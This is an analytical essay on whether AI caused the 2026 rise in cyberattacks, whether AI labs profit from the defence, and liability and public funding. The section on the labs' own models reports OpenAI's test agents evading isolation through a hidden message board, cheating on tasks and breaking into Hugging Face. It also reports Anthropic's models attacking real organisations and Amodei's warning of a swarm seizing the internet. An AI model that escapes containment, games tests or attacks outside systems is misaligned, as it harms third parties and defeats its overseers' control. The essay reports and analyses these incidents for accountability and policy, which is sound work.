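Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, requires companies to report leaks of personal data within three to five days of discovering them, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In October the commission released early figures for leaks caused by hacking, in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026).

| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Number of victims unknown |
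|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 3% |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 7% |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 8% |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 5% |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 6% |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 19% |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 24% |

Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) reported a total of 2,094 for these six and a half months, compared with 1,256 for the whole previous fiscal year, which ended in March.

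The commission counts reports, not attacks. Companies have to report suspected leaks as well as confirmed ones. If a company pays a contractor to handle its data, both may report the same incident. The commission also dates each report by when it arrived, so a break-in from August that a company discovered in October counts towards October. But the figures leave out government bodies, as well as banks, telecoms firms and others that report through a ministry, so the full number of leaks may be higher.

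Double reporting matters most when hackers attack a shared supplier. Suppose 50 web shops send their newsletters through one email service. A hacker who steals the service's address lists has carried out one attack, but the commission could receive 51 reports. A survey by the MM Research Institute, cited in Jiji Press' *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), found fewer than ten breaches a month at such suppliers until the summer but 52 in November. One of them, an attack on Plaid on 13 November, affected about 2,200 other companies.

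A similar incident happened during the 16 days in October. An attack on the cloud provider IDC Frontier on 7 October disrupted services for 495 companies and local governments, according to セカヤサAIブログ's *2026年 情報漏洩・不正アクセスTier表* (2026), a private list of Japanese breaches. The commission's table doesn't show how many of them filed a report. Even if all 495 did, which is very unlikely, the other 335 reports would average 21 a day, nearly four times the spring rate. So this attack could account for much of the October surge, but not all of it.

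Companies may also have become more willing to report. On 7 October the commission published an alert to businesses about large leaks, *「大規模な漏えい等事案を踏まえた対応について（注意喚起）」の公表* (2026), which could have prompted some cautious companies to report incidents they would otherwise not have disclosed. A growing share of reports gave no number of victims, which suggests that more companies were reporting before they knew what they had lost. That fits this explanation, but it would also fit a wave of attacks on suppliers, whose customers often have to wait for details.

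There were signs of a broader increase in reporting before the autumn. The commission received 6,101 reports of all kinds of data breach between April and June, 25.7% more than the average for the previous four quarters, according to MLex's *Japan sees rise in data-breach notifications in April-June, PPC says* (2026). That is roughly 1,250 extra reports, and the hacking reports in the commission's table account for only about 200 of them. Most of the rest presumably had nothing to do with hackers. The increase followed a fiscal year in which reports of all kinds fell from 21,007 to 19,417, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025*.

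But a greater willingness to report can't easily explain the increase in very large leaks. A company that might once have ignored a suspected leak of 200 email addresses could hardly have ignored the loss of a million customers' records. The commission received 22 reports of leaks affecting more than a million people in the first 16 days of October, compared with 19 in the previous six months. Some of the 22 may describe the same incident, but the increase is so large that hackers almost certainly stole much more data.

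Other counts also rose, though by less. Haberler's *Japon şirketlerinde yapay zekayla veri ihlalleri arttı, ekimde 193 vaka bildirildi* (2026), a Turkish news report, gives 193 incidents at Japanese companies for the whole of October, 138% more than in September. The commission's daily rate rose by more than 400% between September and early October. The two sources probably count different things, so the difference between the 193 and the 830 is not evidence that attacks fell in the second half of the month.

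The evidence that AI caused the Japanese surge is much weaker than the evidence that a surge took place. Nippon.com wrote that many of the breaches are "thought to be" the work of hackers using AI tools, but cited no case in which investigators had found such a tool. News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* mentioned the "possible" use of Chinese AI, but also cited experts who blamed the victims' slow decisions for letting the damage spread.

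The timing somewhat supports the AI explanation. Reports began to climb faster after Artex became available in July or August. But in the spring, companies had already reported hacking 64% more often than in the previous fiscal year, so Artex can't be the only cause.

### Britain's "marked rise"

The clearest official statement about AI came from Britain's NCSC on 24 November. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), it said it had seen a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, meaning attacks that used "agentic offensive frameworks" such as Artex. Martin reported that the NCSC named five other frameworks, including PentAGI and Darkmoon.

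The attackers used these tools to try one weakness after another in organisations' internet-facing systems. Some of the attacks caused downtime, and others gave the hackers a foothold inside a network, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*. The NCSC sells no security products and helps victims after serious attacks, so its judgement deserves considerable weight. But "marked" doesn't give the size of the increase, which could be from five incidents to twenty or from fifty to five hundred.

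Some of the increase may come from better detection. Once security staff know what Artex looks like, they will recognise it in incidents that in the summer they would have attributed to an ordinary script.

Hackers may also have replaced older tools with AI. If a gang made 100 attacks with scripts last autumn and 100 with Artex this autumn, its AI-assisted attacks rose from zero to 100, but its total stayed the same and its victims might be no worse off.

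This possibility may help explain an apparent conflict between two British statements. On 3 November, three weeks before the NCSC announced the marked rise, its chief executive, Richard Horne, launched its annual review by warning of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Officials pointed to the huge number of flaws that software makers were finding and fixing, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both statements can be true if AI-assisted attacks were rising but overall exploitation was not, or was rising much less than the number of known flaws.

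Another, simpler explanation is that the annual review, which includes the chapter *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), covers the year to 31 August, so it ends just before the period in which the NCSC saw the rise.

Earlier British figures show that serious attacks can increase quickly without much help from AI agents. The NCSC handled 204 "nationally significant" attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. That was about a year before Artex appeared. Out-Law News' *UK cyber watchdog sounds preparation warning after sharp rise in significant attacks* reported that calls to the NCSC for support stayed level over the same period, so either more of the incidents were serious or staff classified more of them that way.

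The 204 isn't comparable with a similar figure that Horne gave in a lecture at RUSI, a London defence think tank. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its "supporting ecosystem" in the year to May 2026. An attack on a small supplier to a power company could count towards the second figure but not the first, so the two figures don't show that there was no growth.

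The best argument for taking the NCSC's judgement seriously is that it fits an earlier forecast. The NCSC had predicted that by 2027 AI tools would "almost certainly" help attackers exploit known vulnerabilities and so increase the number of attacks on systems without the latest patches. That is very close to what it described in November. An agency that expects a particular kind of attack may be quicker to notice it, but the forecast was specific enough that it could have proved wrong, for example if hackers had used AI mainly to write better scam emails.

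### The FBI's warning and the security companies' figures

On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. The warning is evidence that such attacks are widespread, but it includes no count of them, and a starting date doesn't show how fast they have grown. The FBI may also have started looking for them more carefully after its alert about Artex in November.

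The most precise figure for AI comes from CrowdStrike, a seller of security products, which reported an 89% rise in AI-enhanced attacks in 2025. The company sees a great many attacks, but the meaning of the figure depends heavily on what counts as "AI-enhanced". The term would obviously cover an agent that breaks into a network by itself, but it might also cover a criminal who steals passwords in the usual way and uses a chatbot to translate the ransom note.

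With such a broad definition, the number of attacks counted as involving AI could rise until it included every attack, even if the total number of attacks never changed. CrowdStrike's figure could also rise because the company gained customers or got better at spotting AI. The figure covers 2025, so it can't explain what happened in Japan the following October.

Darktrace, another security company, surveyed more than 1,500 security professionals for its *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), and 87% said they were seeing more AI-driven threats. The survey measures what security staff believe, and people who often read about AI attacks may well suspect AI when they see an unusually well-written scam email.

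Both companies gain if customers worry about AI. Government agencies have a milder interest, since a growing threat helps them win funding. The NCSC's plans include a £70 million centre for finding vulnerabilities, and another £60 million is for the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. Japan's commission perhaps has the least reason to exaggerate AI's role, as its table doesn't mention AI.

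### Why cheaper attacks mean more attacks

The tools the NCSC's attackers used did not let them do anything a typical hacker could not. AI can still greatly increase the number of attacks, just by making each attempt take fewer resources.

An attack is profitable for a criminal, on average, when the chance of success multiplied by the loot is greater than the cost. Suppose a gang has a 1% chance of breaking into a small company and would make $5,000 from it, so each attempt is worth $50 on average. The gang would leave the company alone if an attempt cost $200 in labour, but would go ahead if an AI agent could make the same attempt for $5.

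With $10,000 to spend, the gang could afford 50 attempts at the old price. It would make $2,500 on average and lose most of its money. At $5 an attempt, it could afford 2,000 attempts, which would give it about 20 break-ins and $100,000, even though the gang's skill and each company's defenses haven't changed.

Cheaper attempts also put smaller victims at risk. At a 1% chance of success, a $200 attempt is profitable only if the victim is worth more than $20,000 to the attacker, but at $5 an attempt that threshold falls to $500. A dentist's office might have been safe because nobody would spend an afternoon breaking into it, and it would lose that protection even if its own security stayed the same.

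Scripts had already made attempts cheap, but unlike agents, they rarely adapt when an attempt fails. The NCSC says the frameworks search exhaustively and learn instantly from failure. In the formula, an agent's cost is not much higher than a script's, while its chance of success is closer to a person's.

The invented price of $5 is fairly realistic. In the AI Security Institute's tests, a full-length attempt with DeepSeek cost about $1.19. But that pays only for the model. A gang still has to sell the stolen data or negotiate a ransom, and then launder the money. Much of this work comes after a successful break-in, so its cost grows with the number of victims. If thousands of gangs steal customer lists, the price of a list will probably fall. The number of attacks should therefore rise less than the falling cost of an attempt would suggest.

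This reasoning also doesn't fully apply to spies. A government that wants a foreign minister's email will pay far more than $200 for it, so cheap agents are unlikely to affect whether it attacks the ministry, though they may lead it to attack 200 less important organisations as well.

The commission's figures show no increase in the share of small leaks in October, though one might expect one if the surge in Japan happened because attacks had become easier to attempt. Among reports that gave a number of victims, 96% involved 100,000 people or fewer in the spring, and 93% did in October. But this category is too broad to be a good test, because it includes both a dentist with 2,000 patients and a retailer with 90,000 customers. Attacks on shared suppliers would also hide such a shift, since they are another way to reach many small companies with little effort.

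### Old weaknesses and a serious threat

The NCSC says that none of the weaknesses it saw attackers exploit were new, and that good basic practice would prevent "nearly everything" it has seen. It makes a similar but weaker claim in its annual review, where *Why ‘building strong foundations’ has never mattered more* (2026) says that the basics repel "many" of the most common attacks.

Robert Lee, who runs Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment such as power plant controls, sounds much more worried. In the Financial Times' *The AI cyber threat is already here*, published on 21 November, he called the threat "worse than most people realise". Dragos sells protection against this threat, so his warning calls for some caution, but the company also works with equipment that few others know well.

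The two views are compatible, because the NCSC was describing how attackers get in and Lee was describing how bad the situation is. Attackers can do enormous damage with an old weakness if thousands of organisations still have it. Horne made much the same argument in November, saying that the danger came from vulnerabilities that organisations had "tolerated for far too long" and that attackers could now exploit on a huge scale. Like Lee, he stressed how bad the situation was, warning executives that they might have to explain why food wasn't on the shelves or why the lights were off.

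Both also have reason to think that many organisations are unprepared. In a pilot planned to last four weeks, the British government tested advanced AI systems on its own networks and found hundreds of potential security problems, some of them critical. A small water company probably has many too, since even a government with its own cybersecurity agency has that many.

Basic practice can make some attacks unprofitable. Suppose the small company replaces its old passwords and installs its patches, which cuts the gang's chance of success from 1% to 0.05%. An attempt is now worth $2.50 on average, less than the $5 it costs, so the gang should move on to somebody else. But if breaking into a power company is worth $5 million to an attacker, even a 0.05% chance is worth $2,500, so an attack still pays at either price. With basic practice in place, most attempts on the power company would fail,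 but people would keep trying. Dragos's customers include such organisations, which may be one reason Lee is more pessimistic.

The NCSC's reassurance also applies only to the attacks it has seen, and the agency is less likely to have seen stealthy ones. Patching could not have stopped the two zero-days that the Dutch institute reported in September.

Basic security practice is also becoming harder to keep up with. On 1 December, after OpenAI's models beat the AI Security Institute's hardest test, the NCSC said progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The NCSC now wants IT teams to put fewer systems on the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A hospital that updates its machines one night a month may have followed good practice in 2024, but it falls far short of the new advice.

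The NCSC expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage" in the long run because they control their own systems and can change them, though it says this will take investment. David Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. His view is closer to Lee's than the talk of basic practice suggests.

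## Whether the makers of the danger should profit from the defence

Critics argue that OpenAI and Anthropic gain from a danger they help create, because their models make attacks more likely and the companies also earn money by protecting people from attacks. The critics conclude that people should be suspicious when the companies warn about this danger.

On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other organisations published an open letter warning of AI attacks. John Gallagher, a vice president at Viakoo, which secures industrial equipment and connected devices, responded by email. He wrote that a developer looks "kind of like an arsonist selling fire extinguishers" when it releases ever stronger models while warning that disaster is months away (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode*, 2026).

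Gallagher said only that this invites a cynical reading. A company that makes flammable building panels and also sells sprinklers might be a closer comparison than an arsonist, who wants the fire. Nobody has shown that OpenAI or Anthropic wants criminals to hack hospitals. The panels are useful, the company would rather they didn't burn, and its sprinklers may be excellent, but a building's owner would want someone else's opinion on how many sprinklers to buy.

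### Would attackers have these skills anyway?

OpenAI's main defence is that attackers will get these skills whatever it does. In its April action plan, it argued that AI with strong hacking skills will "almost certainly" become available worldwide, because techniques spread and competitors adapt. Its president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that companies had already released downloadable models whose hacking skills were only a few months behind the best. The security expert Alex Stamos made a similar point on a TWiT podcast, saying that Anthropic's Mythos is not the only model that can find bugs.

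Attackers' behaviour supports this defence fairly well. Artex users mostly connect it to DeepSeek's cheap models, and some attackers steal access to stricter models. If Anthropic had shut down in January, Vapor Panda could probably still have run most of its campaign.

But the argument also counts against OpenAI, because techniques can spread only after somebody develops them. Suppose downloadable models follow the best closed ones by six months. If the leading labs reach a given level of hacking skill in January, criminals have it in July. If all the labs had taken a year longer, criminals might have got it up to a year later, and hospitals could have used the extra time to replace old equipment. The delay depends on how much the makers of downloadable models rely on the leaders' work, which outsiders can't easily measure.

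One lab acting alone would make less difference, since its rivals would probably reach the same level soon afterwards. OpenAI can therefore fairly say that it could not have prevented the danger by itself, but that claim is harder to defend for the leading labs as a group.

Hackers have also used the labs' own products. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, they used Claude against targets that included chemical manufacturers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that before announcing Mythos, Anthropic privately warned senior government officials that the model made large-scale attacks much more likely in 2026.

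More capable models help defenders too, but the Center for a New American Security's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warned that AI might help attackers more, partly because the best models are becoming more expensive to run. A state's spies can presumably afford this more easily than a small water company can.

### When the companies' own models broke in

In 2026 the labs' models also attacked real organisations without any criminal involved. The most serious case began in May and June, when OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't plan to release. It meant to isolate many of the agents from one another and from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to use a shared internal service to leave each other messages and get online.

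An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. The leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance, so they had the service repaired and let testing resume.

The tests asked models to exploit flaws in software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have had no solution. Agents that were stuck rebuilt the message board, shared discoveries and began looking for answers on other companies' systems. Between 10 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, using previously unknown flaws and login details they had found in public. They obtained a limited amount of private data.

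METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated independently and found that about 700 agents took part in the attack, according to TechInformed. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions.

The agents gained nothing from the attack. Most had already got the right answer by cheating but wrongly believed the test would also check their method. One agent reasoned that it should not harm real systems, then went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part.

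OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and accepted that it should have responded to earlier signs. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reported that an alert in June had not stopped the testing, and that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. OpenAI has since isolated its tests more strictly and required monitoring for its more powerful models. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

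A week after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said that its models had attacked outsiders six times, The Economist reported. The Irish Times reported that three organisations had been broken into. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup error left the tests connected to the internet. In September, the company concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In October, after finding further unintended actions on real websites, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

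The problem extends beyond one careless company. Meta disclosed something similar in August, and the UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 attacks on uninvolved people and organisations during its own tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest systems. In the worst of them, an AI tried to subvert an open-source project.

Some people dismissed the companies' disclosures as a bid for publicity. The Economist replied that companies don't usually seek attention by attacking someone and keeping it secret until the victim goes public. The point about motive is convincing, but the charge of secrecy may be unfair. OpenAI says its staff first connected the attack with their own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it, and that it disclosed the connection the next day. Some employees had known since late May that agents were getting online, which is more embarrassing for OpenAI.

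These incidents considerably strengthen the critics' case. A competitor might well have built similar agents, but it was OpenAI's that attacked Hugging Face.

### Do the companies gain from attacks?

Both companies earn money from defence, though the amount is very uncertain from their filings and forecasts. They also give a good deal away. Besides its $100 million in credits for Glasswing, Anthropic promised to donate $4 million to open-source security organisations, according to the blog post *The Zero-Day Intern Never Sleeps* (2026). OpenAI promised $1 billion in support to defenders with few resources.

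The $4 million is the smallest of these sums but the clearest gift, because it is cash. Credits are useful too, but a hospital can spend them only with the company that issued them. A hospital that builds its security routine around Codex for six months may find it hard to leave when the credits run out. OpenAI's charity is also part of its competition with Anthropic. WIRED's *OpenAI Launches Full-Scale Effort to Patch Open-Source Bugs* reported that in June OpenAI announced its free help for open-source projects together with an improved version of its restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber model.

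It is harder to tell whether the companies gain from the danger itself. CSIS describes Anthropic as both the largest threat to cybersecurity and the primary solution, and says demand for Claude boomed after the company released Mythos. But many customers wanted Claude for programming, so Mythos may explain only part of the boom.

The danger also costs the companies money. CSIS notes that restricting Mythos greatly reduced the number of possible customers. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, which it says caused significant costs and delays. CyberScoop reported that fifteen state attorneys general demanded more information about the incident and that Alabama's issued a subpoena.

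OpenAI and Anthropic probably gain when customers fear attacks in general, and lose when investigators trace an attack to their own models. This gives them good reason to stop criminals from misusing Claude or ChatGPT, but much less reason to slow the general advance in hacking skill or to correct a customer who overestimates the threat.

### The open letter of 27 August

OpenAI's letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months" and made separate requests of four groups. The security blog flyingpenguin sorted the early signatories by industry, so they can be compared with the groups asked to act.

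| Group | Main requests | Signatories from the group |
|---|---|---|
| All organisations | Make security an urgent priority for management; repair the most dangerous weaknesses | Banks, card companies, General Motors and others, but no hospital or water company |
| Security and technology companies | Test products against the best AI; help critical services install tools and check repairs | Most large security companies |
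| Governments | Fund the defence of essential services; share intelligence; expand trusted access | None |
| Leading AI companies | Provide model access, "significant funding", training and practical help | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but not Meta or xAI |

Sabin (2026) pointed out in *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* that the letter's signatories made no commitments and set no deadlines. More than 150 organisations eventually signed, but the letter remained voluntary. OpenAI promised $1 billion a week later, which partly filled the gap.

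Flyingpenguin concluded that the letter was signed by the people selling the solution but not by those asked to act. The letter also asks governments to speed up the expansion of trusted access programmes, which OpenAI and Anthropic run. TechInformed reported that one signatory, the password company 1Password, linked the appeal to products it already offered.

But flyingpenguin overstates its case. It claims that no operator of the internet's main networks signed, yet its own table includes the telecoms companies Lumen and Deutsche Telekom. Public bodies rarely sign letters written by companies, so their absence is weak evidence of what they think. Eight of the 17 participants OpenAI first named in its privileged-access scheme did not sign either, including Goldman Sachs and Nvidia. The blog is not neutral either, since the same post promotes Wirken, an open-source program that lets organisations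 control their AI agents themselves.

Some of the letter's advice would do little to increase the labs' sales. It recommends cheaper models for most work and the most advanced ones only for the hardest problems. It also advises organisations to strengthen logins and limit what each user can reach, which they can do without AI. SpecterOps (2026), a security firm that signed the letter, agreed that more defenders need advanced AI but added that wider access requires authorisation and safeguards.

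The signatories stood to gain from their warning, but the forecast also seems to have been largely right. Nine days before the letter, three US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against industrial controllers, including those in water systems, according to SiliconANGLE. By late November the NCSC had seen its "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks.

Gallagher accepted the letter's technical claims. His more practical objection was that it was too optimistic about defenders using the time to repair weaknesses built up over years. He said repairs to industrial systems happen at a "glacial" pace. A water company has to negotiate when to stop its equipment, and a machine that fails to restart can cost a fortune. If he is right, the companies are offering tools that find flaws to customers whose biggest problem is fixing them.

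The American consumer group Public Citizen made a harsher accusation in its statement *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, saying that the companies ask for government help while spending millions on lobbyists to weaken or block safeguards. The group argued that a threat serious enough to demand urgent government action is also serious enough to demand binding rules and independent oversight.

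The statement doesn't specify which company opposed which rule, and the companies may differ. Anthropic has advocated transparency laws, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that such measures "are not enough". But none of the letter's requests to governments would restrict AI companies. That omission is better evidence for Public Citizen's complaint than the list of signatories is.

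### Amodei's swarm

On 12 September Amodei gave a much more dramatic warning in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that a more capable version of the swarm of agents that had attacked Hugging Face might seize the whole internet within 6–12 months and keep control through a "persistent botnet", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*. A botnet is a large group of hijacked computers under common control.

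Amodei called on the industry to slow down and proposed a three-part plan. According to Franzen's *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (2026), he committed Anthropic to the first part without waiting for its rivals. TechSpot's *Anthropic CEO warns AI botnet swarms could soon take over the internet* (2026) reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman backed a slowdown.

Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that outside experts doubted the scenario was feasible. Their doubts are well founded because a swarm would have to break into phones, home routers and company servers that run very different software, and keep control of them while their owners tried to remove it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were far from able to do this. They got in each other's way, and OpenAI could stop them because they depended on its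 test runs.

Wilson (2026) reports in *The AI cyber threat is already here* that many security professionals also think worst-case scenarios distract people from what states and criminals already do with AI. Even Robert Lee of Dragos, who is alarmed by present attacks, told Wilson that the threat is "not as bad as people want to imagine".

The period Amodei gave runs from March to September 2027, so it is too early to call the prediction wrong. It will be hard to judge even then, because he described what a swarm could be capable of, and a year without a takeover would not prove that one was impossible.

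### How to judge a seller's warning

A warning is more believable if the person who gives it loses something by doing so. Anthropic seemed to give up income in April when it withheld Mythos Preview from general release. But the decision also drew enormous attention. The Week's *AI arms race* quotes The Economist's observation that Anthropic had created excitement about something it did not plan to release. Stamos complained that the company talked about Mythos as a kind of "avenging cyber God". By October vetted customers could apply to use a Mythos model, so Anthropic had only delayed some of the income.

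Amodei's call for a slowdown is better evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic can't sell a slowdown and would have to delay its own products. But a pause for every company might benefit whichever lab was ahead, so the step Anthropic promised to take alone is more persuasive than the parts of the plan that depend on its rivals. Anthropic filed to sell shares six weeks after the essay. A warning of catastrophe is an unusual way to promote shares, though it does present the technology to investors as extremely powerful.

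OpenAI's actions are similarly mixed. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run of the kind that had gone wrong, which is a sacrifice for a company racing its competitors. But it paused only after its models had attacked another company, and it released GPT-6 Astra the following month.

The August letter looks less self-serving than a warning of vague dangers that recommended only the labs' own products. It gave no precise dates and included a request for wider access to the labs' models, but much of its advice would help an organisation that never bought anything from them.

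Customers can judge security advice without settling what Amodei or Altman believes. A hospital deciding whether to replace its old passwords, for example, can follow the NCSC, which gives similar advice and sells no security products. It should be more careful when only a seller recommends an expensive purchase.

### Making developers liable

The Economist argued in August that developers should be accountable when their models get out of control. Rune Kvist, who runs a company that insures AI firms, says that under American law hacking is a crime only if somebody intended it. If no human did, there may be no crime, and the victim has only a limited ability to sue. Kvist called this "unacceptable", though his company would presumably sell more insurance if the law changed.

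Gabe Weil of the Institute for Law and AI proposes strict liability, the rule that applies to people who keep wild animals. If a tiger escapes, its owner pays for the harm even if the cage was well built. Under the same rule, OpenAI would have to compensate Hugging Face even if no one proved that OpenAI had been careless.

The best argument for holding developers liable is that it gives them a financial reason to take precautions. Suppose a test has a 1% chance of causing $50 million in damage to another company, an expected loss of $500,000. A liable developer would save money by spending $200,000 on a precaution that prevents the damage, but a developer that never pays for such damage might skip it. OpenAI already monitored many of its other systems but not the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. It says its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before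 the break-in. Liability would give developers a strong reason to use such a monitor during tests.

Rules about releasing products would not have covered this case. In July Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, proposed that labs test their own models and withhold any they could not verify as safe, but OpenAI's model attacked during that kind of test. The Next Web reported that Europe's incident-reporting rules might not apply to the model either.

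Liability is much harder to apply when a criminal misuses a model. Suppose a gang plans an attack with DeepSeek, writes some of the code with Claude and gets into a company's network with an employee's stolen password. A court would struggle to divide responsibility for the damage. The victim might sue Anthropic simply because the gang is in hiding and DeepSeek is in China. To protect itself, Anthropic might then refuse more security work, including legitimate requests from hospitals.

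CSIS says the law is unsettled on whether AI developers are liable when their models are misused. At present, it says, the hacked organisation is typically held liable, as when government bodies sued Change Healthcare for failing to protect consumers' data. CSIS expects a developer's liability to depend on rules about who may have its models. It compares developers with American gun makers, which are generally immune from liability for gun deaths but can lose that protection if they knowingly break the rules on sales.

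This suggests treating the two situations differently. Strict liability makes sense for attacks by a developer's own agents during training or testing, when only the developer has control. For crimes by customers, it would be fairer to base liability on whether the developer followed sensible rules on access.

### Paying for the defence

Liability would do little to protect a water company with twenty-year-old pump controls. The August letter asks governments to pay for defending essential services that lack the staff or money to do it themselves. The case for this is strong because the harm spreads far beyond the company that chooses how much to spend. If attackers shut down a town's water plant, the hospital and every household suffer, and they can't switch to a supplier with better security.

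The main difficulty is that public money could go to the companies that raised the risk. A town that spends a $100,000 grant on AI credits pays OpenAI or Anthropic, but it might get more protection by hiring a technician to replace default passwords and take old controllers off the internet. Governments should therefore let towns choose what to buy. They could also recover some of the cost through a levy on AI companies, although foreign makers of downloadable models would probably avoid it.

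Recent American policy has gone partly in the other direction. The federal government's funding agreement for MS-ISAC, the information-sharing body in OpenAI's pilot, ended in September 2025, according to flyingpenguin. The nonprofit that runs MS-ISAC signed the August letter, so it was also requesting funding that it could use itself.

A government could instead require AI companies to serve hospitals and water suppliers at a fixed price, much as electricity companies often have to serve every household in their area. Hospitals would then not have to rely on temporary credits or on an AI company considering them important enough. CSIS expects small and foreign firms to suffer the heaviest losses, partly because the labs have given large companies access first.

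But a model is of little use to a hospital with nobody to run it. A duty to supply the strongest models would also give access to many organisations with weak security, and thieves could steal it from them. CSIS suggests that an AI company or a trusted third party could scan a customer's network without giving the customer the model. Requiring companies by law to offer that service would be safer than requiring them to hand over access, though someone at the hospital would still have to make the repairs.

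The best argument for leaving this to the market is speed. OpenAI and Anthropic had security products on sale within months, while a White House meeting in August on how to assess models ended with no public commitments, The Economist reported. Some protection is also already cheap. Brockman said ChatGPT, using a publicly available model, found 13 issues with his personal website in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. This anecdote comes from a seller, and Brockman acknowledged that many of the issues probably weren't exploitable on their own. Still, a small business could try this without a grant. He also said that competitors offer similar tools. Competition should help keep prices down.

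But a market gives an AI company little reason to prevent harm to people who aren't its customers. Buyers can avoid a lab with a poor safety record, but they couldn't have refused to buy the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because it was never on sale. The market also does little for a water company that can't afford the product or the staff to use it. Banks and software companies can probably buy the protection they need. A liability rule would have helped Hugging Face more, and the water company needs public money.
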